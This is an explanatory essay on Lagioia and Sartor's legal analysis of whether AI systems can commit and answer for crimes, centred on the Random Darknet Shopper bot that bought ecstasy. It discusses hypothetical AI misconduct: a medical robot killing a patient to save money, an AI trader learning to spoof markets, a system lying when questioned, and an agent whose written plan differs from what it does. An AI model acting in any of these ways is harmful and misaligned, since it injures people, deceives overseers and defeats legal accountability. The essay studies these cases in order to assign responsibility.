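# Lagioia and Sartor on AI systems under criminal law

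## The article, its question and the Random Darknet Shopper

*AI Systems Under Criminal Law* (2019), by Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor, is an article in legal theory about what the law should do when an artificial intelligence system does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Lagioia and Sartor are legal scholars at the University of Bologna and the European University Institute in Florence. The journal *Philosophy & Technology* published their article online on 15 July 2019 and in print in its 2020 volume. The article examines whether an AI system can meet the legal requirements for a crime, discusses a real case in which a shopping program bought ecstasy pills for an art gallery, and compares ways lawmakers could respond.

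Lawyers had already written a good deal about AI in civil law, such as who pays for the damage a system causes and whether a contract concluded by software is valid. Lagioia and Sartor found little on criminal law outside the debate on autonomous weapons and the law of war. They name two exceptions, Gabriel Hallevy and Ugo Pagallo, who both published on the subject in 2013. Hallevy is the best-known defender of punishing AI systems. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, quote him as seeing "no substantive legal difference" between the criminal liability of corporations and that of AI. The article also draws on a 2009 paper by Sartor about the intentionality of software agents, meaning when it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to them.

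When a machine does harm, prosecutors can usually look for a person who built it for that purpose, set it to work knowing what it would do, or took too little care. Lagioia and Sartor are concerned with the responsibility gap that arises when no such person can be found. An AI system may carry out a criminal act that no human planned, foresaw or directed. Somebody may still owe compensation under civil law, but nobody is criminally responsible.

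Lagioia and Sartor also ask whether the legal response to a death caused by a machine should depend on what went on inside the machine. They compare two medical robots. The first treats a patient according to existing protocols, and the patient dies of an allergy the robot did not know about. The second knows that its patient has an allergy and that a certain drug will be fatal, and it gives the drug to kill the patient, perhaps to save the cost of an expensive treatment. A human who did what the second robot did would be guilty of homicide.

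Lagioia and Sartor think it may have to, for reasons that do not depend on blaming the robot. They regard an intention to harm as a particular kind of defect, which engineers can remedy just by stopping the robot from adopting the malicious aim, leaving its abilities intact. Preventing accidental deaths requires them either to restrict what the robot does or to make it better at foreseeing side effects. Deliberate harm is also the graver danger. A self-driving car built to carry passengers safely kills somebody only when something unusual happens, whereas an autonomous weapon sent to kill a particular person does so whenever it works as planned.

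The argument about prevention assumes that engineers can find the malicious aim in order to remove it. That is plausible for a program with an explicit list of goals, but much less so for a deep neural network, whose internal states may be impossible to read, as Lagioia and Sartor acknowledge. The example also assumes that a robot can know things and choose to kill, which is much of what the article has to establish.

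More broadly, Lagioia and Sartor argue that AI systems that complied with criminal law would respect the core of morality, because criminal law prohibits the most serious harms that people do to one another. They make an exception for *mala prohibita*, acts that are crimes because a legislature has chosen to forbid them. Many lawyers would put buying drugs in that class, which makes the article's main case a rather mild example of what worries Lagioia and Sartor.

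### The elements of a crime

Most serious offences have an outward part, the *actus reus*, and a mental part, the *mens rea*. The *actus reus* is the act or omission, together with any circumstances and results that the offence requires. Murder, for example, requires a death, while buying illegal drugs requires no result beyond the purchase. Some offences consist of a state of affairs, such as possessing drugs. Lagioia and Sartor exclude anything in the agent's mind from the *actus reus*, so on their account a person who hits someone during an epileptic seizure has performed the *actus reus* of assault but is not criminally liable.

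The mens rea comes in several grades. Suppose a nurse gives a patient a drug and the patient dies. If the nurse meant to kill the patient, the nurse acted with intention. If the nurse suspected an allergy and gave the drug anyway, the nurse was reckless, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Negligence requires no awareness of the risk, so a nurse who never looked at the chart was negligent if a reasonably careful nurse would have looked. The grade required for a conviction depends on the offence. Lagioia and Sartor take it that only intention is enough for the purchase of illegal drugs.

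In addition to both parts, punishment requires that the accused have the mental capacities that make someone answerable for a crime, which is why the law treats young children differently from adults.

Lagioia and Sartor define an AI crime as a case in which an AI system itself satisfies both the outward and the mental part of an offence, regardless of how the legal system treats it. By this definition, the robot that kills to save money has committed an AI crime, but the robot that did not know of the allergy has not. The definition leaves open whether anyone should be punished.

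If a legal system regulates AI crimes separately from other malfunctions, it can do so in two ways. One is to impose duties only on humans. Users, developers and deployers (the people or companies that put a system to use) would then face criminal sanctions for contributing to the system's crime, or would have to pay compensation, stop using the system or reprogram it. They might escape these burdens if the system's conduct was excusable. Lagioia and Sartor give the example of an autonomous car that intentionally damages somebody's property to save its passenger.

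The other way is to impose duties on the AI system as well. The system would then face its own sanctions, either similar to those for humans, such as fines, or specific to machines, such as reprogramming. The law would have to recognise the system as a legal person to do this.

### Legal personhood in the thin sense

Lagioia and Sartor start from the Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen, who described a person in law as a bundle of rights and obligations. On this view, calling something a person means only that it has legal rights or duties, or would have them if certain conditions were met. Lagioia and Sartor set aside the ideas of reason, freedom and dignity that philosophers and theologians have tied to personhood.

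Legal personhood can be understood in a thick or a thin sense. A person in the thick sense has roughly the legal position of an ordinary human being, who can own property, is protected against crimes and must respect the lives and belongings of others. A person in the thin sense is the addressee of at least one legal norm. Slaves in late Roman law and in eighteenth-century American law were persons only in the thin sense. They were subject to criminal law, and some criminal norms protected them, but they had nothing like the legal position of free people.

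Lagioia and Sartor choose the thin sense of "person" because criminal law, for their purposes, consists of duties and sanctions. An AI system would be a person under criminal law if a norm imposed a duty on it and breaching that duty triggered a criminal sanction against it. This definition does not settle whether the system may own property or whether anyone may switch it off. It also lets them avoid the long dispute about the moral status of machines. Calling an AI system a person in this sense does nothing to justify punishing it, so Lagioia and Sartor look for a justification in the effects of punishment.

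### The Random Darknet Shopper

The Random Darknet Shopper, the shopping program at the centre of the article, was a work of art. Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, who work together as !Mediengruppe Bitnik, made it for an exhibition about the darknet at the Kunst Halle St. Gallen, a gallery in eastern Switzerland. The darknet is a part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software, and its markets sell a lot of contraband. The program had $100 in Bitcoin to spend each week.

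The artists later explained how the Random Darknet Shopper worked in a conference talk, Mediengruppe Bitnik's *Ecstasy 10x yellow Twitter 120mg Mdma*. A small script controlled a web browser and logged in to Agora, which they recalled as the biggest darknet market of the time. It chose a category at random, collected all the items under $100, chose one at random, paid for it and sent the seller the gallery's address. It needed human help only with captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, according to CoinDesk's *Here's How a Dark Market Bot Sent Ecstasy to an Art Gallery* (2014).

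The first purchase was a set of keys that supposedly belonged to the British fire brigade. Later ones included a cap with a hidden camera, counterfeit jeans and a scan of a Hungarian passport. In the sixth week the program paid $48 for ten yellow ecstasy pills with the Twitter logo on them. They came from Germany, vacuum-packed inside a DVD case, and the artists displayed them with the other purchases.

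According to CoinDesk, the artists had consulted a lawyer before the opening and worried, among other things, that gallery staff might end up in possession of drugs if they had to fetch a parcel from the post office. The lawyer believed that art experiments served a higher public interest.

On 12 January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed, the public prosecutor's office of St. Gallen seized the whole work. Sophos' *Police seize robot and its shopping* (2015), citing the artists' blog, reported that the office's stated aim was to destroy the drugs so that they could not endanger anyone. The prosecutor could have charged several people with possession, among them the artists, the curator and the museum staff. Weisskopf and Smoljo had never touched the pills, and they understood possession under Swiss law to mean having drugs on one's person or in one's own space. They still came forward,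 partly to protect the staff, and said that any charge should be brought against them. Their lawyer expected a fine at most.

In April the prosecutor dropped the case. Gorton (2015) reports in *Police release MDMA-buying online art bot without charge* that the authorities tested the pills, found MDMA, destroyed them and returned everything else. Both the article and press reports such as Vice's take the prosecutor's reasons from the artists' summary of the order. According to that summary, the prosecutor considered possessing the ecstasy a reasonable means of starting a public debate, and found that the public interest in the questions the work raised justified exhibiting the pills despite a small risk to third parties.

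Lagioia and Sartor attribute this outcome to the Swiss constitution's protection of art. The artists, however, said in their talk that the letter told them they were allowed to break certain laws to raise certain questions in society, but did not specifically mention freedom of art. In either case, the decision concerned humans who possessed and exhibited drugs. It did not settle anything about the purchase, which is the offence Lagioia and Sartor analyse, or about whether a program could be held criminally responsible for it.

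The article gets a few facts wrong, though none of the errors affects its legal argument. It says the program started in November 2014 and places the exhibition in Zurich, which is where the artists come from. The exhibition opened in St. Gallen on 18 October, according to Next Nature (2015), and The Glass Room's *Random Darknet Shopper* dates the seventh purchase, a pair of trainers, to 5 November. The pills reached the gallery in November, which may explain the error about the start date. The article's closing date of 11 January, a Sunday, is correct. The World's *The Darknet is a space for vice* (2015), published later that week, reports that the show closed on the Sunday and the seizure followed on the Monday. The article also lists a fake Louis Vuitton handbag among the exhibits, but the artists say it never arrived and the seller refunded the money.

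How the program chose its purchases matters more. It checked the price and then, in effect, picked at random. Lagioia and Sartor understand an intention as a plan an agent commits to after deliberating on its beliefs and desires, and the script did not deliberate. It had bought *The Lord of the Rings* for a dollar two weeks before it bought ecstasy, and nothing in the artists' description suggests that it could tell the two apart. Weisskopf described the group's interest in such systems as "Not intelligent, but autonomous" in Exposing the Invisible's 2015 interview *Anonymity*.

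The Random Darknet Shopper performed the outward part of a drug offence without the mental part, so it did not commit an AI crime as the article defines it. Lagioia and Sartor hedge, writing that the bot appears to have committed a crime, or at least to have done what would be a crime for a human. The case shows that software can carry out a criminal act and leave people unsure who is responsible. Because the bot formed no criminal intention, the case cannot be used to test whether machines form such intentions.

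The case probably did not leave a responsibility gap either. Ryan Calo, an American law professor, had discussed a randomly shopping bot as a hypothetical at a conference the year before. In *A Robot Really Committed A Crime*, he thought that someone who received an illegal item from such a bot might escape criminal liability for lack of mens rea, even if she had programmed it herself. But he also said, according to Splinter's *Robots are starting to break the law*, that purposely leaving a bot on the darknet until it came back with contraband "seems hard to distinguish from intent". Smoljo accepted responsibility for everything the bot did. Lagioia and Sartor deal with the uncertainty through five scenarios that vary what the humans intended and what the system could work out for itself.

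Abbott and Sarch, who consider the original case relatively straightforward, change the facts as well. They imagine a "Random Shopper" that buys necessities for college dormitories and improves through machine learning. Its developers let it buy only from Amazon, but it learns that other sites are cheaper and that some people define necessities more broadly. One day it orders ecstasy in a way its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. Unlike Weisskopf and Smoljo, these developers did not send their program to a market they knew to be full of drugs, so it is much harder to say which of them, if any, has committed a crime.

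## Whether an AI system can commit a crime and answer for it

If a learning version of the shopping bot orders ecstasy and none of its developers is guilty, the program may still have committed an AI crime. To do so, it must have performed the outward part of the offence with the awareness and intention the offence requires. Lagioia and Sartor think some AI systems can meet both conditions. They accept that machines are far less complex than human psychology, but they compare the two at a level of abstraction where only the function of a mental state matters, so any state that functions as a belief counts as one.

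### The outward act

Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge, wrote that an act "is always a voluntary muscular contraction, and nothing else". If he was right, software cannot act. Lagioia and Sartor reject this view because it does not account for all the crimes people can be held responsible for. A person can commit a crime by possessing drugs, which involves no movement. Employers are sometimes liable for what their employees do. A person committing a computer crime does little more than send electronic impulses.

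Lagioia and Sartor reduce the act element of a crime (*actus reus*) to a material performance that others can observe. A robot that smashes an object meets this definition, as does a program that erases an electronic memory, or even a machine that only carries out a remote operator's instructions. Since they count sleepwalkers' movements as *actus reus*, nothing about a machine's inner workings could disqualify it.

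In her doctoral dissertation in law, *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Alice Giannini calls this definition narrow and objects that it leaves out a long dispute about what an act is. Some theories require the act to be willed, which means the agent must be conscious of the movement and in control of it. Under these theories, a sleepwalker has not acted. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have adapted, likewise requires conduct that includes a voluntary act. According to Giannini, Freitas, Andrade and Novais (2014) treat the voluntariness of an act as a separate question from *mens rea* and think it is too early to say that AI systems act with volition.

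The objection is a weaker challenge to the idea of an AI crime than it might seem. An AI crime includes the mental element by definition, and a system that chose a purchase after comparing alternatives controlled what it did in a way that a sleepwalker does not. Giannini herself notes that some legal systems convict corporations, which have no feelings, because they can make rational decisions, and that the same capacity might be enough for AI. Consciousness is a harder requirement to meet. If a willed act requires consciousness, evidence that a program deliberates cannot show that it acted, and the question of *mens rea* does not arise.

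### Awareness

To commit an intentional offence, an agent must be aware of what it is doing, of the relevant circumstances and of any result the offence requires. Lagioia and Sartor borrow an account of awareness from Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people such as pilots keep track of their surroundings. Endsley distinguishes three levels of awareness: perception, comprehension and projection.

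A self-driving car perceives when its cameras and lasers pick up shapes on the road ahead. It comprehends the situation when it combines these readings with stored patterns and recognises one of the shapes as a pedestrian in its path. It projects when it estimates where the pedestrian will be in two seconds and what will happen if it keeps its speed.

A car can fail at Endsley's higher levels, comprehension and projection. An Uber test car did so in March 2018, when it hit and killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The American crash investigators, whom Giannini quotes, traced the failure to the car's design, which made no allowance for jaywalkers. Because the woman was away from any crosswalk, the car did not classify her as a pedestrian and wrongly predicted her path. It would be strange to say that the car knew it was about to hit someone.

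Where a system manages all three levels, Lagioia and Sartor conclude that it is aware in the sense that criminal law needs. They regard human and machine information processing as different ways of implementing the same functions. This standard is fairly easy to meet. They accept that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had information about its opponent's possible moves and devised rational ways to win. Readers who think that awareness involves conscious experience will reject this conclusion.

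Whether a system can commit a crime also depends on what it is aware of. Lagioia and Sartor mention the Random Darknet Shopper as an example of perception, since it reliably read prices from web pages. But to buy drugs intentionally, an agent has to know that they are drugs, and knowing their price is not enough.

### Intention

A person who shoots to kill intends the death in the strict sense. The same is not true of someone who would like to kill but is too afraid to try, a terrorist who blows up a building expecting but not aiming to kill the people inside, or a reckless driver who knows that somebody might get hurt.

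For Lagioia and Sartor, intention involves more than wanting and predicting. They take from the American philosopher Michael Bratman the idea that it is a commitment to a plan. A person's intentions must therefore be consistent with each other, though their desires may conflict. As Hal Ashton explains in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), a person in London who intends to fly to Los Angeles tomorrow cannot also intend to fly to Shenzhen.

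Computer scientists have used Bratman's theory to build software called belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Such an agent has a belief store for its information about the world, a goal store for what it is trying to achieve, and a plan library. Each plan is a series of actions with conditions for considering the plan and for reconsidering it.

Lagioia and Sartor give the example of a bot whose user asks it to buy a certain music track at the lowest price it can find within 15 minutes. The bot's goal store holds the aim of getting the track cheaply, and its belief store records the prices it finds. After 15 minutes, it believes that a particular seller has the best price. This belief satisfies the conditions for a plan to buy from that seller, and the bot selects the plan. It now intends to buy the track there, and will do so at the first opportunity without deliberating again, unless something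 makes it reconsider, such as the seller withdrawing the offer.

Buying a song is legal, but a bot with the same design could be looking for cheap painkillers. If its belief store records that the cheapest ones are illegal and it selects the plan to buy them anyway, then on this account it has both the awareness and the intention required for a drug offence.

A database does not contain beliefs just because a programmer has labelled it "beliefs". To decide whether an internal state represents a belief or a goal, Lagioia and Sartor use a test from Sartor's earlier work that does not depend on labels. A state represents a belief if the system adopts it because a certain situation exists and if it helps the system behave as that situation requires. A state represents a goal if the system tends to bring about a certain result while in that state and leaves the state once it has the result.

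Sartor has kept this part of his position. In *‘Hard AI Crime’* (2024), Elina Nerantzi, a legal scholar at the European University Institute, and Sartor adopt the claim that some AI agents can form criminal intentions and apply it to financial markets. Their example is an AI trader whose only goal is profit. It learns that it can make money by spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. Nobody told it to manipulate the market, and manipulation is not its final aim, but criminal law treats the means a person chooses as intended along with the end. Ashton cites an English case from 1960 in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court found that he had still intended to corrupt a public official.

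The trader is a better example than the medical robot that kills its patient to save money, because it needs only an ordinary commercial goal. It also shows why lawyers might care whether a machine can intend something. Placing and cancelling orders is a crime only if the trader meant to cancel from the start, so if a machine cannot intend anything, it can do exactly what a human spoofer does without anyone committing the offence.

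### Proving intention

Courts have never been able to observe intentions directly. The trial judge in *R v Moloney*, an English murder case that Ashton discusses, told the jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off". Lagioia and Sartor consider three ways to prove that an AI system intended something.

Investigators could inspect the system to find out what it estimated its action would cause, which Ashton sees as a great advantage that algorithms have over human defendants. Lagioia and Sartor are more doubtful, because the system may have changed since the act, with no record of its earlier state, and because even a full examination of a deep neural network may not reveal its beliefs and goals. The system may also never have made such an estimate. As Ashton points out, some algorithms learn which actions bring rewards without explicitly predicting the results, and they have mastered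 a variety of games in this way.

Investigators could instead question the system. A program with explicit beliefs and goals can report what follows from them. Getting a system to explain why it formed a belief or made a choice is much harder. In either case it might lie, because somebody built it to lie or because telling the truth would hinder its objectives, such as making a profit.

Finally, a court could presume intention from the consequences. Criminal law already presumes that human offenders intended a result if they acted with full awareness and the result was highly likely and foreseeable. Lagioia and Sartor suggest applying the same rule to AI systems that assess the probable outcomes of their actions, using records of what the systems computed at each stage.

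This presumption requires awareness, so someone still has to establish what the system knew. With a human defendant, jurors can rely on their sense of what any ordinary adult would have realised. Ashton warns that they have no such sense for algorithms, which come in many designs and may lack common sense. The presumption also does not cover results that are intended but unlikely, as when an assassin means to kill his target but fires from so far away that he will probably miss.

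Giannini reads Lagioia and Sartor as ruling out both inspection and questioning, which seems too strong. They conclude that it may be possible to detect a system's intentions in its architecture or presume them from its behaviour, so they do not rule out inspection where it works.

### Systems without a belief store

The music bot is convincing partly because its designers built it to fit the theory. Ashton, who wrote his paper at University College London, notes that BDI agents belong to symbolic AI, the older tradition of programming with explicit logic, whereas recent advances have come from statistical methods. He adds that Bratman's theory and symbolic AI influenced each other in the 1980s. Lawyers who rely on Bratman may therefore be adopting assumptions about how a machine thinks.

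Ashton offers a definition of intention that does not depend on the design of the system. An agent directly intends a result if four conditions hold:

- it could have acted differently
- it is able to observe or infer the result
- it foresees, by its own estimate, that its action can cause the result
- it aims at the result, either explicitly or implicitly

An implicit aim exists when the agent had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause the result. This definition is useful for systems with no readable list of goals, but it is too broad. Somebody who drives to work foresees a small chance of hitting a cyclist and could have stayed at home. Read literally, the definition implies that this person intends the collision, so it fails to distinguish intention from risk-taking. Ashton defends the clause as reflecting how courts infer aims from conduct, though he notes that a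 car built to minimise bad outcomes might never drive.

Ashton treats side effects more precisely. Suppose a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance money. Ashton says that he intends the passengers' deaths even if the bomb is unlikely to explode, because they are almost certain to die if his plan succeeds. Lawyers call this oblique intention. It depends on the man's own estimates, so he intends the deaths even if the police have secretly sold him a dud. Ashton expects algorithms to commit crimes as side effects more often than as aims, since a program focused on one outcome can easily fail to account for others.

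Today's AI agents mostly consist of a large language model connected to tools that let it search the web, run code or make purchases. They have no separate belief store or plan library. Many write out their reasoning and plans before they act, but this text is not a reliable substitute, because a language model may write down one plan and act on something else. The music bot, by contrast, buys from a seller because it has selected the plan to do so.

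Lagioia and Sartor's test for goals is broader than the BDI design and could in principle cover language-model agents. An agent that tries one way after another to complete a purchase, and stops when it succeeds, behaves as if it has the right kind of internal state. Confirming this would require finding the state inside a neural network, a difficulty Lagioia and Sartor raise themselves. Their argument rests on BDI agents, so it does not show that their account applies to language-model agents.

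Recent legal work has largely stopped looking for intent in an AI system's internal states. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that intent in law was never simply a description of someone's inner state. Courts infer it from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay also ran two experiments on AI agents. One tested whether the agents would keep pursuing an objective through a cascade of failures, and the other tested whether they would devise negotiation strategies that nobody had programmed. Gervais and Nay cite the results as evidence of persistent goals and emergent strategy. Such persistence is at least a sign of commitment in Bratman's sense.

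Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, similarly use a system's observable goal-directedness as a proxy for intent and its predictive processing as a proxy for foresight. But neither pair wants to hold the machine responsible. Gervais and Nay attribute its conduct to the people behind it, and Mukherjee and Chang use their proxies to trace which humans were at fault. Both approaches require only that a system act as if it had intentions. The American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Gervais and Nay cite, would not go even that far, and describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions.

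### Responsibility and the partial psychopath

An agent that acts with intention may still lack the capacities that would make it answerable for a crime. It must also be reason-responsive, meaning that it can recognise reasons for and against an act and act on them. Lagioia and Sartor draw on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who set two conditions. The process that led to the act must be the agent's own, and it must be one that would respond to strong reasons in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances.

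Lagioia and Sartor identify three capacities that may matter to whether an agent can answer for a crime. The agent should be aware of its conduct and its effects. It should understand the relevant norms and sanctions, and how the sanctions would affect its interests. It may also need a moral motivation to comply, which in humans usually comes from feeling that the act is wrong. They believe that AI systems can have this awareness and that some already represent norms and take possible sanctions into account. They leave open whether any system has real moral motivation, so it matters whether a system needs it.

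Lagioia and Sartor consider people whom the legal philosopher Antony Duff calls partial psychopaths, who can plan and act prudently but have no moral understanding. A partial psychopath knows that the law forbids murder and that murderers go to prison, and may refrain from murder for that reason alone. An AI system is in a similar position if it cares only about its own or its user's interests and counts sanctions among the things that damage them.

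The law generally holds partial psychopaths responsible. Some scholars disagree, including Stephen Morse, who would commit them to institutions under civil law instead of punishing them. These scholars argue that blaming and punishing people for acts whose wrongness they cannot understand violates their fundamental rights. Lagioia and Sartor reply that this objection does not apply to AI systems, unless we seriously regard AI systems as having fundamental rights. They conclude that an AI system does not need moral motivation to be criminally responsible. They do not infer that AI systems should be punished, because that depends on what the legislature has enacted and on whether punishment would deter.

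The argument about rights leaves out responsibility. If it is unfair to punish psychopaths, the reason is presumably that they are not fully responsible for what they do. A machine's lack of rights would mean, at most, that punishing it wrongs nobody. It would not make the machine any more responsible than a psychopath. That leaves the argument from legal practice, and a critic such as Morse thinks the practice is a mistake.

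Five years after the article first appeared, Sartor took the opposite view, writing with Nerantzi that AI agents which respond to prudential reasons but not to moral ones "lack the moral competence that is required for criminal responsibility". They cite the same theory by Fischer and Ravizza, but compare AI agents not to psychopaths but to infants and people with mental disorders, who may act intentionally without being able to respond to the relevant reasons. They do not expect this to change soon, because AI developers are trying to build competent systems rather than conscious ones.

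Nerantzi and Sartor endorse what prevailing theories of criminal law demand, so the two positions cannot be reconciled by reading theirs as only a description of those theories. They argue that criminal law should stay morally distinctive and should not bend the principle that only culpable agents deserve conviction. Sartor has changed his mind about whether responsibility requires moral capacity, and the main text of the later article does not mention the change. He still thinks that machines can form criminal intentions and that sanctions might deter them, but he and Nerantzi now want to use those sanctions in a separate system outside criminal law.

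The new position is easier to reconcile with the idea that a conviction expresses blame. But it makes psychopaths a bigger problem, because if responsibility requires responding to moral reasons, it is hard to see why courts should convict people who cannot respond to them.

Nerantzi took up the comparison on her own in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?* (Nerantzi, 2025). She limits it to rational, strategic psychopaths, leaving aside impulsive or erratic ones. Such psychopaths and AI agents both pursue their goals effectively and lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion. She quotes Jack Henry Abbott, a diagnosed psychopath with a long criminal record, who wrote that he knew a whole range of emotions only through words, reading and imagination, a description that would also fit a language model fairly well.

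Nerantzi acknowledges that psychopaths are conscious human beings who could in principle have moral emotions, whereas AI agents lack them because, as far as anyone can show, they feel nothing. She still thinks the comparison is useful because it can expose inconsistencies in how the law treats the two. A legal system that convicts psychopaths but exempts machines because they lack moral understanding would need to identify another difference between them. Consciousness is the obvious candidate, but Lagioia and Sartor's functional account of the mind leaves it out.

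## Who is criminally liable when an AI system commits a crime

The people who built an AI system or set it to work can sometimes be criminally liable for what it does, even if no machine can be. To work out when, Lagioia and Sartor consider five versions of the Random Darknet Shopper's drug purchase. They vary what the artists intended or could have foreseen, and how much the bot could understand. The simplest bot has no relevant mental abilities. Others have abilities like those of an animal, a young child or a mentally incompetent adult, and the most capable bot has the mens rea for the offence. The bot is never liable in these scenarios unless the law makes it a legal person. The table gives Lagioia and Sartor's conclusions about the humans' liability.

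| Scenario | The humans | The bot | Are the humans liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Instrument | Intend the crime or know it will happen | Lacks mens rea | Yes, as perpetrators acting through the bot |
| 2. Accomplice | Intend the crime or know it will happen | Has mens rea | Yes, as accomplices |
| 3. Unreasonable risk | Do not intend the crime but could have foreseen it | With or without mens rea | Only if the offence covers recklessness or negligence |
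| 4. Excess | Intend one crime, but the bot commits another | With or without mens rea | Yes for the planned crime, and for the other if it was a probable consequence |
| 5. No human fault | Neither intend the crime nor take unreasonable risks | With or without mens rea | No |

### When the humans want the crime

Suppose the artists want ecstasy and program a simple bot to buy it. They have the criminal intention, but the bot makes the purchase, so a court needs a way to attribute its act to them. Lagioia and Sartor use the doctrine of innocent agency, under which someone who commits a crime through another person is guilty as the perpetrator if that other person lacks the required mental state or capacity. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, cites an English case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court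 convicted the husband of murdering the child.

The perpetrator behind a bot could be its programmer or its user, depending on who set it up to commit the offence. It is less certain that software counts as an "agent" for this purpose, though Abbott and Sarch think it plausibly could. They also cite an American federal statute that punishes anyone who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had committed it themselves.

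If the bot's abilities are more like an animal's, Lagioia and Sartor compare it to a dog. An owner who orders a dog to attack somebody commits the assault. If the dog bites unprompted, the owner usually owes only compensation, though a reckless or negligent failure to control a dangerous dog can be a crime. They discuss the disobedient dog under this scenario too, which is odd because the artists here want the crime to happen. The disobedient dog is a better comparison for cases where the humans are careless or blameless.

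Nerantzi and Sartor describe a real crime in which software was only a tool. They trace the 2010 "flash crash" on American stock markets to Navinder Sarao, who was running a spoofing program from his bedroom in his parents' house in Britain. The authorities followed the program's digital trail back to him.

The Greek legal scholar Sachoulidou, in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, doubts that such cases are always easy. A person who does not understand how a system works cannot be sure it will do what they want, and may therefore lack the foresight that intention requires. This is a problem mainly for results the person merely accepts. Someone who sends out a bot to buy drugs is aiming at the purchase, even if the bot may well fail.

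Next, suppose the bot itself knows that it is buying drugs and intends to. If it were a person, it and the artists would be accomplices, for example as joint perpetrators or conspirators. Lagioia and Sartor conclude that the bot is not liable because it is not a legal person.

Lagioia and Sartor say less about how this affects the artists. An accomplice normally helps or encourages another person to commit an offence, and a bot that is not a legal person cannot commit one. It would be strange if the artists went free because their tool was too intelligent, and a court could avoid that result by extending innocent agency to any agent that the law cannot hold responsible.

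### When the humans are careless

In the third scenario, the artists do not want drugs, but they release the bot on the darknet without restricting the sites it can visit or the goods it can buy. Lagioia and Sartor compare them to the owner of a dog that has already injured someone. An owner who is legally required to muzzle the dog and fails to do so may be guilty of a crime if it injures someone again.

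Whether the artists are guilty depends on whether recklessness or negligence is enough for the offence of buying illegal drugs, which Lagioia and Sartor leave open in this scenario. If it is enough, the artists may be guilty. If the offence requires intention, they are not guilty, and if the bot had that intention, it carried out every element of the offence but no one is criminally responsible. This is a responsibility gap even though humans are at fault. If the artists had carelessly sent a human assistant who decided to buy drugs, they would not be guilty of the purchase either, but the assistant would be.

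Lagioia and Sartor blur the distinction between negligence and recklessness. They write that the artists had not anticipated the purchase, which would make them negligent, but go on to discuss liability for recklessness, which requires awareness of the risk. If the offence requires recklessness, the artists would not be liable for merely failing to anticipate the purchase, unless the law accepts a vague awareness of danger as sufficient (Kimberly Ferzan's "opaque recklessness").

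They also say an unlawful outcome was highly probable. If the artists knew that, they came close to knowing the bot would commit a crime, which would put them in the first scenario. It is therefore hard to say which scenario fits the real artists, who chose a market they knew was full of contraband.

### When the bot goes beyond the plan

In the fourth scenario, the artists send the bot to buy drugs and it also buys weapons. Lagioia and Sartor compare this to a bank robbery in which one robber shoots and kills a guard, which was not part of the plan. Under the doctrine of natural and probable consequences, the other robbers are also guilty of the killing if a reasonable person would have foreseen it. Lagioia and Sartor say this doctrine applies in continental Europe and under English common law. They conclude that the artists are liable for the weapons if buying them was a probable consequence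 of the plan.

This is wrong about English law, as the UK Supreme Court's decision in *R v Jogee* (2016) shows. Jogee had shouted encouragement outside a house while his friend stabbed a man in the hallway. The trial judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he took part in the attack and realised that his friend might use the knife to cause really serious harm. The Supreme Court held that the prosecution had to prove that Jogee intended to assist or encourage the crime, and that his foresight was only evidence of that intention.

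The judges found the probable-consequence test in an eighteenth-century treatise by Michael Foster and concluded that the courts had abandoned it in the nineteenth century. In 1831, for example, two men went out to steal apples and one of them attacked a watchman with a bludgeon. The judge ruled that the other man was guilty of the attack only if both had meant to use extreme violence against anyone who tried to catch them.

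The rule that *Jogee* overturned dated from 1985 and also differed from Lagioia and Sartor's version, since it required the accomplice to have actually foreseen the further crime as a possibility. English law had therefore abandoned their version long before *Jogee*, which came more than three years before their article. Krook makes a related mistake by relying on the 1985 rule in a paper written ten years after the court rejected it.

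The doctrine exists in the United States, where Abbott and Sarch cite a federal appeal court that adopted it in 1982. In England, the artists would not be guilty of buying the weapons merely because they should have foreseen it. The UK Supreme Court gives the example of someone who encourages a friend to take a bicycle without permission and return it after use. If the friend keeps the bicycle, the friend is guilty of theft, but the person who encouraged it is guilty only of the lesser offence of unauthorised taking.

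English law can still impose liability in some of these cases. A person who intends to help with any of a range of crimes is guilty of whichever one happens. In an earlier case, a man guided terrorists to a country inn, knowing that they planned a violent attack but not whether they would use guns or bombs, and the courts held him liable for the bombing. By analogy, an artist who tells the bot to bring back any contraband it can find could be liable for the weapons. It is also easier to hold someone liable for a death than for additional purchases, because a person who takes part in an unlawful act that any reasonable person would see as risking some harm is generally guilty of manslaughter if it kills somebody.

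Abbott and Sarch consider further harm that nobody could have foreseen, such as when hackers use an AI system to drain a fund of currency and unexpectedly shut down an electrical grid. They suggest constructive liability, which builds a more serious crime out of a lesser one. In American law, for example, a burglar who startles a homeowner into a fatal heart attack may be guilty of felony murder, even without having foreseen the death.

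Abbott and Sarch conclude that there is no gap here because criminal law has familiar tools for such cases. But they acknowledge that felony murder would not cover the property damage, and they propose a new offence that would. If a legislature has to create that offence, existing law has a gap.

### When no human is at fault

In the last scenario, the artists have taken reasonable care and the bot buys drugs anyway. If the bot lacks mens rea, the purchase is an accident, for which the artists may owe compensation under civil law. If it has mens rea, it has committed a hard AI crime, one for which no human is criminally responsible. The responsibility gap is clearest here, if machines can form intentions.

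Abbott and Sarch instead ask whether the law can trace a system's conduct back to a human who is at fault. If it can, they call the conduct reducible, and they expect nearly all AI crimes to be reducible. Conduct may be irreducible in practice because thousands of people contributed to the software, or because the relevant people acted long ago or far away. It may also be irreducible as a matter of legal policy, if several people made mistakes that were each too small to deserve punishment but together caused serious harm. Lagioia and Sartor's scenarios don't cover such cases because Lagioia and Sartor treat the artists as one party with one state of mind.

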